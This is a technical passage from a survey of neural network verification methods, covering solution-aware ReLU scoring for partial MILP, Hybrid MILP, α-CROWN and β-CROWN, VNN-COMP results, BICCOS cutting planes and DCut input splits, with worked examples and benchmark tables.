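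### Scoring each ReLU from one LP solution

Afzal's method finds ReLUs that a particular spurious counterexample depends on, but it does not measure how much giving each one a binary variable would improve the bound. Measuring that exactly would require solving a separate MILP for every candidate. Liao and colleagues' solution-aware scoring (SAS) estimates the improvement for all candidates from a single LP.

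Suppose the verifier wants a lower bound on a neuron m. It first solves the LP, in which no ReLU is open. The solution assigns a value to every neuron, including an input x* and an output y* for each ReLU. For a ReLU in the layer just before m, with weight w into m, the score is

|w| · (y* − max(0, x*)).

The bracket is the amount by which the relaxed output exceeds the true ReLU output at the LP's solution. In the running example, the LP's minimum is at x* = 0 and y* = 1, so the score is 1. Giving the ReLU a binary variable also raises the bound by 1, from −0.5 to 0.5.

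If the margin contained +y₁ instead of −y₁, the LP would make y₁ as small as the triangle allows. The triangle's lower sides coincide with the ReLU, so the score would be 0, and giving this ReLU a binary variable would not tighten the bound. The rule |w|(u − l) ignores the sign of the weight, so it gives 4 in both cases.

For a ReLU two layers before m, the verifier has to follow the correction through the layer in between:

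1. Replace y* by the real output, max(0, x*).
2. Change the inputs of the next layer's ReLUs accordingly.
3. Update the outputs of those ReLUs. Where the weight into m is positive, the LP had already set the output to its real value, so recompute max(0, input). Where the weight is negative, the output lies on the upper side of the triangle and moves along it, with slope u/(u − l).
4. The score is the resulting increase in m.

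The following network needs these steps. Let x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], and let

y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  h = 1.5 − y₁,  m = ReLU(h) + x₁ + x₂ + 1.

The interval of h is [−0.5, 1.5], so both ReLUs are unstable. The network carries x₁ + x₂ to the output through another ReLU that is always on. The LP's minimum is m = −0.5, at x₁ = x₂ = −1 with y₁ = 1 and h = 0.5.

The second ReLU outputs 0.5 in this solution, its real value for h = 0.5, so its score is 0. The real output of y₁ is 0. Correcting it raises h and the second ReLU's output to 1.5 and m to 0.5, so the score of y₁ is 1. Opening y₁ does raise the bound to 0.5, the exact minimum. A rule that considers only the layer just before m would open the second ReLU, which would not improve the bound.

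The score never underestimates the gain from opening a ReLU, because the four steps construct a point that satisfies all the constraints with that ReLU open. Here that point is x₁ = x₂ = −1, y₁ = 0 and m = 0.5. The minimum of m with y₁ open is therefore at most 0.5, so the bound can rise by at most 1. If a ReLU scores 0, opening it alone cannot raise the bound.

Scores that do not use the LP's solution have no such guarantee. Liao and colleagues adapted two, which they call global scores, from branch-and-bound verifiers, where they are used to choose the next ReLU to split. Global scores start from the triangle's largest error, its overshoot at zero, and multiply it by the weights on the path to m. They also multiply by u/(u − l) at each unstable ReLU on that path, since they do not use the LP's solution to determine whether the ReLU is on or off. For y₁ the overshoot is 1 and the factor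 at the second ReLU is 1.5/2, so the global score is 0.75. This is too low, because h is positive in the LP's solution and its ReLU passes on the whole change.

A global score can also be too high. If m contained x₂ − x₁ instead of x₁ + x₂, the LP's minimum would be at x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1, where the triangle for y₁ is exact. Opening y₁ would not raise this minimum, and y₁'s solution-aware score would be 0, but its global score would still be 0.75.

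Solution-aware scores rate each ReLU separately, which can mislead when the bound improves only if several are opened together. In the example with p + q, the LP's maximum of 3 occurs at x₁ = 1 for every value of x₂. Suppose the solver returns x₂ = 1. Then p is exact and scores 0, while q is too high by 1 and scores 1. Opening q alone does not lower the maximum, because the LP can still reach 3 at x₂ = −1, where q is exact and p is too high. Only opening both gives the true maximum of 2. The counterexample-guided loop would open both within two rounds, because each round marks at least one more ReLU. Liao and colleagues instead open many ReLUs at once.

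### How many binary variables each rule needs

Liao and colleagues compared the rules on CNN-B-Adv, a convolutional CIFAR-10 network with 16,634 ReLUs and about two million parameters. For one image, they computed the average interval width in the fourth layer with up to 30 open ReLUs. Solution-aware scoring needed 4 open ReLUs to match the rule from *Divide and Slide* with 24, hence their claim of six times fewer binary variables. In the worst case, a MILP with 4 binary variables takes 16 LPs, and one with 24 takes almost 17 million. Solution-aware scoring also needed fewer open ReLUs than global scoring, with 10 instead of 22 on this image and about a third as many on a second one. They report similar patterns for other images.

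Solution-aware and global scoring differ less in runtime than in the number of ReLUs they select. Global scoring selects many irrelevant ReLUs, but these add little to the solver's work. They do make the runtime about twice as variable from one output neuron to the next.

Solution-aware scores are a poor guide to branching order because the LP's solution describes only one branch, while the solver has to deal with all of them. With 60 open ReLUs, Gurobi took 306 seconds with its own order, 281 with the order from global scores and 971 with the order from solution-aware scores.

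Choosing a few ReLUs also works better than starting a full MILP and stopping it early. In a deep layer of a small MNIST network, partial MILP with six open ReLUs reached an average interval width of 2.80 in 21 seconds. Full MILP needed 407 seconds to reach the same width, and after 606 seconds it had reached 2.74. Partial MILP with eight open ReLUs reached 2.69 in 27 seconds. Both methods used the same intervals for the earlier layers.

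On 6×100, Liao and colleagues computed the second layer's intervals once with LPs and once with partial MILP. The more accurate intervals from partial MILP led to much tighter intervals in the third layer. This supports using many small MILPs, one for each bound, instead of a single large MILP for the margin.

### Hybrid MILP on hard networks

Hybrid MILP, the verifier that Liao and colleagues built on this method, first runs α,β-CROWN to settle the easy images, for 10 seconds on the smaller networks and 30 on the two largest. For the remaining images, it computes the intervals layer by layer with partial MILP. On the fully connected networks, it gives binary variables to 48 ReLUs for each neuron in the second layer, 21 to 24 in the third and 11 to 14 in the fourth. The number falls to between one and four by the eighth layer, because deeper problems are larger. For each output neuron, it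 is 14 to 17. The last three ReLUs in each range get binary variables only if their scores exceed 0.01.

On CNN-B-Adv, it opens 200 ReLUs for each neuron in the second layer, none for the third layer and between 45 and 300 for the outputs.

The tests used the first 100 images for each network. The radii were 0.026 for the networks with 100 neurons per layer, 0.015 for those with 200, 0.035 for 6×500 and 2/255 for CNN-B-Adv. The table shows the share of undecided images and the average time per image. An image is undecided if the verifier could not prove robustness and α,β-CROWN could not find a counterexample. Refined β-CROWN is the version of α,β-CROWN that computes early intervals with full MILPs. The last column is the time that Hybrid MILP adds to its short α,β-CROWN run, divided by the number of additional images it proves robust.

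| Network | ReLUs | α,β-CROWN, 10 or 30 s limit | α,β-CROWN, 2,000 s limit | Refined β-CROWN | Hybrid MILP | Added seconds per additional image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6×100 | 500 | 57%, 6.9 s | 50%, 1,026 s | 13%, 92 s | 13%, 46 s | 90 |
| MNIST 6×200 | 1,000 | 50%, 6.5 s | 46%, 930 s | 9%, 80 s | 8%, 71 s | 150 |
| MNIST 9×100 | 800 | 63%, 7.2 s | 58%, 1,163 s | 21%, 102 s | 15%, 61 s | 110 |
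| MNIST 9×200 | 1,600 | 56%, 6.8 s | 54%, 1,083 s | 16%, 83 s | 8%, 78 s | 150 |
| MNIST 6×500 | 3,000 | 51%, 16 s | 50%, 1,002 s | not feasible | 10%, 402 s | 940 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 16,634 | 22%, 8.7 s | 20%, 373 s | not feasible | 11%, 417 s | 3,700 |

(For 9×100 with the 2,000-second limit, another table in the paper gives 930 seconds.)

With a 2,000-second limit, α,β-CROWN left 20 to 58% of the images undecided. Hybrid MILP left 8 to 15% undecided and took an average of 46 to 417 seconds per image. Raising α,β-CROWN's limit from 30 to 2,000 seconds settled at most five more images out of 100 on any of these networks.

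On the 9×200 network, Hybrid MILP verified 83% of the images. RefineZono had verified 32% of a larger sample, taking 860 seconds per image. Hybrid MILP used hardware and a solver that were several years newer, and its initial α,β-CROWN run settles 35% of the images before any MILP begins. But most of the remaining proofs come from the partial MILPs, which suggests that refining individual neurons works better than RefineZono's results implied.

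Liao and colleagues also searched for the largest radius they could certify for one MNIST image on 6×500. Partial MILP reached about 0.105 (the paper prints 1.054, evidently a misprint, since attacks succeed at about 0.11). α,β-CROWN reached 0.0467 with a time limit of 10,000 seconds. Problems this close to the true limit are slow to solve. The average partial MILP took 45 seconds at a radius of 0.1, compared with 1.4 seconds at 0.035.

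Hybrid MILP improves much less on Refined β-CROWN than on ordinary α,β-CROWN. On 6×100 and 6×200, Hybrid MILP and Refined β-CROWN leave almost the same number of images undecided, and Hybrid MILP is at most twice as fast. Liao and colleagues conclude that alternatives to partial MILP are more than ten times slower on hard problems, but their own figures for these two networks contradict this. The claim is more plausible for larger networks, where Refined β-CROWN cannot run.

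The runtimes also come from different hardware, since α,β-CROWN ran on a GPU with more than 4,096 threads and the partial MILPs used 20 CPU threads. Liao and colleagues set the number of open ReLUs by hand for each type of network. For the four smallest networks, they chose it to bring the runtime close to Refined β-CROWN's. They did not run GCP-CROWN, an extension of α,β-CROWN that is slightly more precise on these networks, because it needs a commercial solver they did not have.

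The Hybrid MILP experiments used only ReLU networks, six of them chosen to be hard to verify. The seventh was a CIFAR-10 ResNet trained to be easy to verify, and α,β-CROWN had already settled every image on it, so none were left for Hybrid MILP.

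## Do optimised slopes and branch and bound use the same time better?

The main objection to LP and MILP refinement is that a GPU may recover the same precision much faster. LP and MILP solvers usually run on CPUs and work on a few problems at a time. Back-substitution consists of matrix multiplications, which a GPU can do for hundreds of subproblems at once. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) argued for replacing most LPs with a method now known as α-CROWN, which became the basis of α,β-CROWN.

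### Tuning the slopes

DeepPoly bounds an unstable ReLU from below with either y ≥ 0 or y ≥ x. α-CROWN uses y ≥ αx, where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. It sets the slopes by a quick rule and then repeats three steps:

1. Run back-substitution with the current slopes to get a lower bound on the margin.
2. Compute the gradient, which gives the change in the bound for a small change in each slope.
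3. Move every slope a little in the direction that raises the bound, keeping it between 0 and 1.

Every choice of slopes gives a sound bound, so the verifier can stop after any step and keep the best bound so far.

The earlier example z = p − 0.5q, with p = ReLU(x), q = ReLU(x + 1) and x in [−1, 1], has one slope to tune. DeepPoly's lower bound on z is −1, and the LP's is −0.5, which is exact. Substituting p ≥ αx gives the bound that the LP's multiplier μ gave earlier, with α in place of μ:

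−0.5 − |α − 0.5|.

At α = 0 the bound is −1. Two gradient steps of 0.2 move α to 0.2 and then 0.4, and the bound rises to −0.8 and then −0.6. The next step overshoots to α = 0.6, where the bound is again −0.6, so the steps have to shrink to approach α = 0.5, where the bound is −0.5, the same as the LP's.

Salman and colleagues showed that the slopes correspond to the LP's dual variables, so with the same intervals the best slopes give exactly the LP bound. Optimising the slopes by gradient steps may give a slightly looser bound, but Xu and colleagues report that it is one to two orders of magnitude faster than solving the LP.

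α-CROWN also shares the LP's limits. In the running example, the margin depends only on the upper bound of the unstable ReLU, so there is no slope to tune, and the bound stays at −0.5.

### When tuned slopes beat an LP

An LP takes the intervals of all earlier neurons as fixed inputs. It cannot improve them during the solve, because the triangle's upper side, u(x − l)/(u − l), would not be linear if l and u were variables. α-CROWN also computes those intervals by back-substitution, so its gradient steps improve the slopes that determine them as well.

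Adding a layer to the example shows the difference. Let h = z + 0.5, which equals ReLU(x) − 0.5x and is never negative. Let g = ReLU(h), and let the output be h − g, whose true value is always 0.

| Method | Interval of h | Lower bound on h − g |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | [−0.5, 0.5] | −0.5 |
| One LP with DeepPoly's intervals | [−0.5, 0.5] | −0.25 |
| α-CROWN with α = 0.5 | [0, 0.5] | 0 |
| LP for every neuron | [0, 0.5] | 0 |

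The single LP has to treat g as unstable, although its constraints imply h ≥ 0. With α = 0.5, the interval of h no longer crosses zero, so g = h.

Xu and colleagues saw the same pattern in a test with 200 gradient steps. α-CROWN's bound started well below that of an LP built on untuned intervals but quickly overtook it. A new LP with the tuned intervals then gave a slightly tighter bound than α-CROWN.

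α-CROWN cannot beat an LP for every neuron, because each of its intervals is at best as tight as the LP's. It therefore replaces the LP half of RefinePoly well. Getting past the limit that Salman and colleagues proved takes joint constraints, binary variables or splits.

### Adding ReLU splits

When branch and bound splits an unstable ReLU, the ReLU becomes linear in both subproblems, so its relaxation error disappears. However, plain bound propagation does not enforce the condition on the ReLU's input that made it linear.

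Take h = ReLU(x) − 0.5x again and the property h > −0.1. In the "on" subproblem h = 0.5x, which is −0.5 at x = −1, although the ReLU is off there. In the "off" subproblem h = −0.5x, which is −0.5 at x = 1. Neither bound proves the property, and no ReLU is left to split. Here the verifier could shrink the interval of x to match the split, but in a deeper network the split condition involves a weighted sum of many neurons. Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound with this kind of bound propagation is incomplete for this reason.

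An LP keeps the split conditions as constraints. The verifier Planet combined linear relaxations, ReLU splitting and LPs in 2017, and Neurify followed in 2018. According to *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026), Neurify adds each split to an LP that encodes the whole network. Xu and colleagues call the LP solver only when bound propagation gets stuck. In their experiments, they called it once 12,000 subproblems were open.

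β-CROWN, the method in *Beta-CROWN* (2021), handles the conditions without an LP solver. It attaches a multiplier β ≥ 0 to each split. In the "on" subproblem x ≥ 0, so subtracting βx can only lower the expression:

h ≥ 0.5x − βx = (0.5 − β)x ≥ −|0.5 − β|.

At β = 0.5 the bound is 0, and the "off" subproblem works the same way. Any β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound, and the verifier tunes the β values together with the slopes. INVPROP later applied the same method to output constraints.

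### How much faster the GPU search was

Xu and colleagues compared α-CROWN in branch and bound with verifiers that solve an LP for each subproblem. Each query asked whether a CIFAR-10 image could get one particular wrong label. The tools had one CPU, one GPU and a limit of 3,600 seconds. The table gives average times and numbers of subproblems. BaBSR chooses splits with a simple score, and GNN-online chooses them with a trained neural network.

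| Queries | BaBSR, with LPs | GNN-online, with LPs | α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base network, easy | 523 s, 585 | 207 s, 269 | 12 s, 2,589 |
| Base network, medium | 1,335 s, 1,471 | 638 s, 546 | 42 s, 9,233 |
| Base network, hard | 2,875 s, 1,843 | 1,255 s, 968 | 634 s, 96,755 |
| Wide network | 3,326 s, 455 | 1,642 s, 389 | 375 s, 53,481 |
| Deep network | 2,855 s, 365 | 1,846 s, 196 | 82 s, 1,439 |

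The easy queries give the cleanest comparison, because no tool ran out of time and α-CROWN used BaBSR's splitting score. α-CROWN examined over four times as many subproblems as BaBSR, but each took about 5 milliseconds instead of 0.9 seconds, so the search was 44 times faster. On the hard queries, α-CROWN's advantage over GNN-online shrank to a factor of two. It examined a hundred times as many subproblems as GNN-online but left 13% of the queries unsolved, compared with 15.6%.

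These LPs bounded subproblems rather than hidden neurons, so the experiment does not test RefinePoly's kind of refinement. It does show how much looser the bounds in a search can be when each one is 200 times faster to compute.

### One deep search or many small problems

α,β-CROWN runs one search for each wrong label, and in the worst case that search has to consider every combination of unstable ReLUs. RefinePoly and partial MILP solve thousands of small problems and reuse each resulting interval in all later ones.

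Suppose a network contains ten copies of the neurons p = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and q = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), each copy with its own two inputs. In every copy, the next layer computes r = ReLU(p + q − 2.5), and the property to prove is that the ten r's sum to less than 0.1. Since p + q never exceeds 2, every r is 0, but the triangle relaxation allows each r to reach 0.5. Solving ten MILPs with two binary variables each shows that every r is 0, which proves the property.

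A search that splits only the p's and q's needs three subproblems to settle one copy: p off, p on with q off, and both on. A single unsettled copy still allows 0.5, so the search must settle all ten in every branch, which takes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 subproblems. If it splits the r's first, it needs only 31. When some r is on, all three cases for its p and q contradict p + q ≥ 2.5, and the β multipliers let the verifier close those subproblems regardless of the other copies. The search can therefore be as short as the list of MILPs, but only with a good splitting order.

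### What the competitions measured

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each team chooses among cloud machines of equal cost, with or without a GPU, so the tools are compared at the same hardware cost. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The organisers then rescale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100.

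*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports the scores for 16 regular benchmarks, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports them for 24. The last column is based on the teams' own descriptions from 2026.

| Tool | 2025 score (of 1,600) | 2026 score (of 2,400) | Properties proved, 2026 | LP or MILP solver |
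|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | MILP on smaller networks |
| Vibecheck | | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | MILP as one of several methods |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | none named |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | LP |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | none named |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,055.5 | 878 | none named |
| Bright | | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | MILP for some subproblems |
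| n2v | | 984.5 | 632 | LP |
| SuperSimple | | 665.3 | 544 | none |
| ACT | | 650.3 | 799 | optional |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 489.3 | 683 | LP |

(The table leaves out SobolBox, which searches for counterexamples by sampling, and Agate, which scored 0 in 2026.)

According to both reports, the best tools combine bound propagation on a GPU with branch and bound. That supports the objection, but the top two tools of 2026 also use MILP solvers. α,β-CROWN combines a MILP with α-CROWN's intervals on small enough networks, and Vibecheck combines MILP solving with tuned slopes and a GPU search. None of the tools is described as refining a chosen share of each layer's neurons, as RefinePoly does.

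SuperSimple gives an idea of how much tuned slopes can prove without splitting. It looks for a counterexample, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops. It proved 544 properties, about 27% of α,β-CROWN's total. By the organisers' count, it took part in 17 benchmarks and α,β-CROWN in 24, so some of the gap may come from networks that SuperSimple could not handle.

The competition rewards quick answers. The time limits for most benchmarks add up to six hours or less, which allows 116 seconds per property on ACAS Xu and 20 seconds on a set of sentence classifiers. Liao and colleagues argue that past competitions concentrated on fairly easy cases and that developers therefore tuned their tools for those cases.

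### Where extra time stops helping

Extra time helps branch and bound little on networks not trained to be verifiable. The number of subproblems it can examine grows in proportion to the time, but the number it needs can double with each additional ReLU it has to split. Going from 10 to 2,000 seconds allows 200 times as many subproblems, which adds fewer than eight levels to a full binary tree.

Liao and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN with both time limits. The table gives the share of images it proved robust. The last column is the added time divided by the number of additional images proved robust.

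| Network | 10 s limit | 2,000 s limit | No counterexample found | Added seconds per additional image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6×100 | 33% | 40% | 90% | 14,600 |
| MNIST 6×200 | 46% | 50% | 96% | 23,100 |
| MNIST 9×100 | 23% | 28% | 86% | 18,500 |
| MNIST 9×200 | 35% | 37% | 91% | 53,800 |
| MNIST 6×500 | 41% | 44% | 94% | 33,200 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 34% | 42% | 62% | 4,600 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, trained for verification | 25% | 25% | 25% | no gain possible |

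On 9×200, RefineZono needed 14,300 seconds for each image it proved that DeepPoly could not, about a quarter of the figure here. The comparison favours RefineZono, because the images α,β-CROWN leaves unproved after ten seconds are harder than those DeepPoly leaves unproved. It still suggests that a long search is a poor use of time on this network.

The older tool nnenum, which relies on LPs, did better than α,β-CROWN on 6×100 with a limit of 10,000 seconds. It verified 49% of the images, in an average of 4,995 seconds.

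The strongest evidence against the objection comes from α,β-CROWN's own results. On the 6×100 and 9×200 networks, refining the early layers with full MILPs before the search leaves less than a third as many images undecided as the 2,000-second search alone, and takes less than a tenth of the time. Beyond about 2,000 ReLUs, full MILPs are too slow and partial ones are needed instead.

Training networks for verification does not remove every hard case either. Ladner and colleagues describe a 2026 benchmark with six image classifiers trained to be certifiable. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 properties, including 14% of those for the worst network.

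### Feeding solver-style constraints into bound propagation

Newer methods add the kind of constraint that a MILP solver would use but keep most of the computation on the GPU. MILP solvers tighten their relaxations with cutting planes, or cuts, which are linear inequalities that exclude fractional values of the binary variables without excluding any valid solution. GCP-CROWN, an extension of α,β-CROWN, takes cuts from a MILP solver and uses multipliers to include them in bound propagation. On large networks, the solver may not find any cuts before time runs out.

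Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, get the cuts from the search itself with a method called BICCOS. Ordinary branch and bound closes a subproblem once it has proved it and carries nothing over to the other branches. BICCOS turns the proof into a constraint. Let aᵢ be the binary variable that is 1 when ReLU i is on. If the verifier has proved the property for all inputs where the ReLUs in a set P are on and those in a set N are off, no counterexample can have that combination, so

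Σ aᵢ (over P) − Σ aᵢ (over N) ≤ |P| − 1.

For example, if the property holds whenever ReLUs 1 and 3 are both off, the cut is a₁ + a₃ ≥ 1.

Two cuts are enough to prove the property p + q < 2.1 for the neurons p and q from before. When p is off, q is at most 2, so the property holds and we can add the cut a_p ≥ 1. The same argument with q off gives a_q ≥ 1. These cuts force both ReLUs on, so p + q = 2x₁ ≤ 2, which completes the proof. Like DeepSRGR's intervals, the cuts hold for every possible counterexample but not for every input, since both ReLUs are off at x₁ = −1, x₂ = 0.

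The two cuts come from searches that begin with different ReLUs. BICCOS grows many shallow search trees of this kind before the main search. It also tries to shorten each cut by dropping ReLUs that the proof did not need, because a cut with fewer ReLUs excludes more combinations. Zhou, Brix and colleagues report that BICCOS finds hundreds of useful cuts per search and consistently verifies more properties than other leading tools. It also works on the competition's CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks, which are too large for cuts from a MILP solver. α,β-CROWN has included BICCOS since winning the 2024 competition.

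Hjort and Rezine's tool, DCut, cuts the input box instead. Verifiers that split the input usually halve the range of one input at a time, which can fail on very simple networks. For example, the output x + ReLU(y − x) with x and y in [0, 1] equals the larger of x and y, so it never exceeds 1, but the triangle gives a bound of 1.5. However often a verifier halves the range of x, the bound on the piece next to x = 1 stays above 1. DCut splits along the line y = x. The output is y on one side and x on the other, so this single cut proves that the output never exceeds 1.

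In deeper layers, a ReLU's input is not a linear function of the network's inputs, so DCut cuts along the linear bounds from bound propagation. It creates up to three subproblems: one where the lower bound is at least 0 and the ReLU is on, one where the upper bound is at most 0 and the ReLU is off, and one for the strip between them. It then rotates the coordinates so that one axis is perpendicular to the cut, and solves small LPs to find a box around each piece. These LPs contain only the inputs and the cuts so far, not the whole network.

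Hjort and Rezine tested DCut on the ACAS Xu networks against ReluVal, which halves one input at a time. DCut needed fewer subproblems on 93.5% of the instances. On one instance, it finished after proving 64 subproblems, while ReluVal needed 33,000. But DCut was faster on only 11.6% of the instances, because the LPs took longer than the splits they saved. Hjort and Rezine did not compare it with α,β-CROWN, whose ReLU splits would also solve the two-input example in one step. ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, and the LPs grow with the number of inputs, so each cut would take longer on images.
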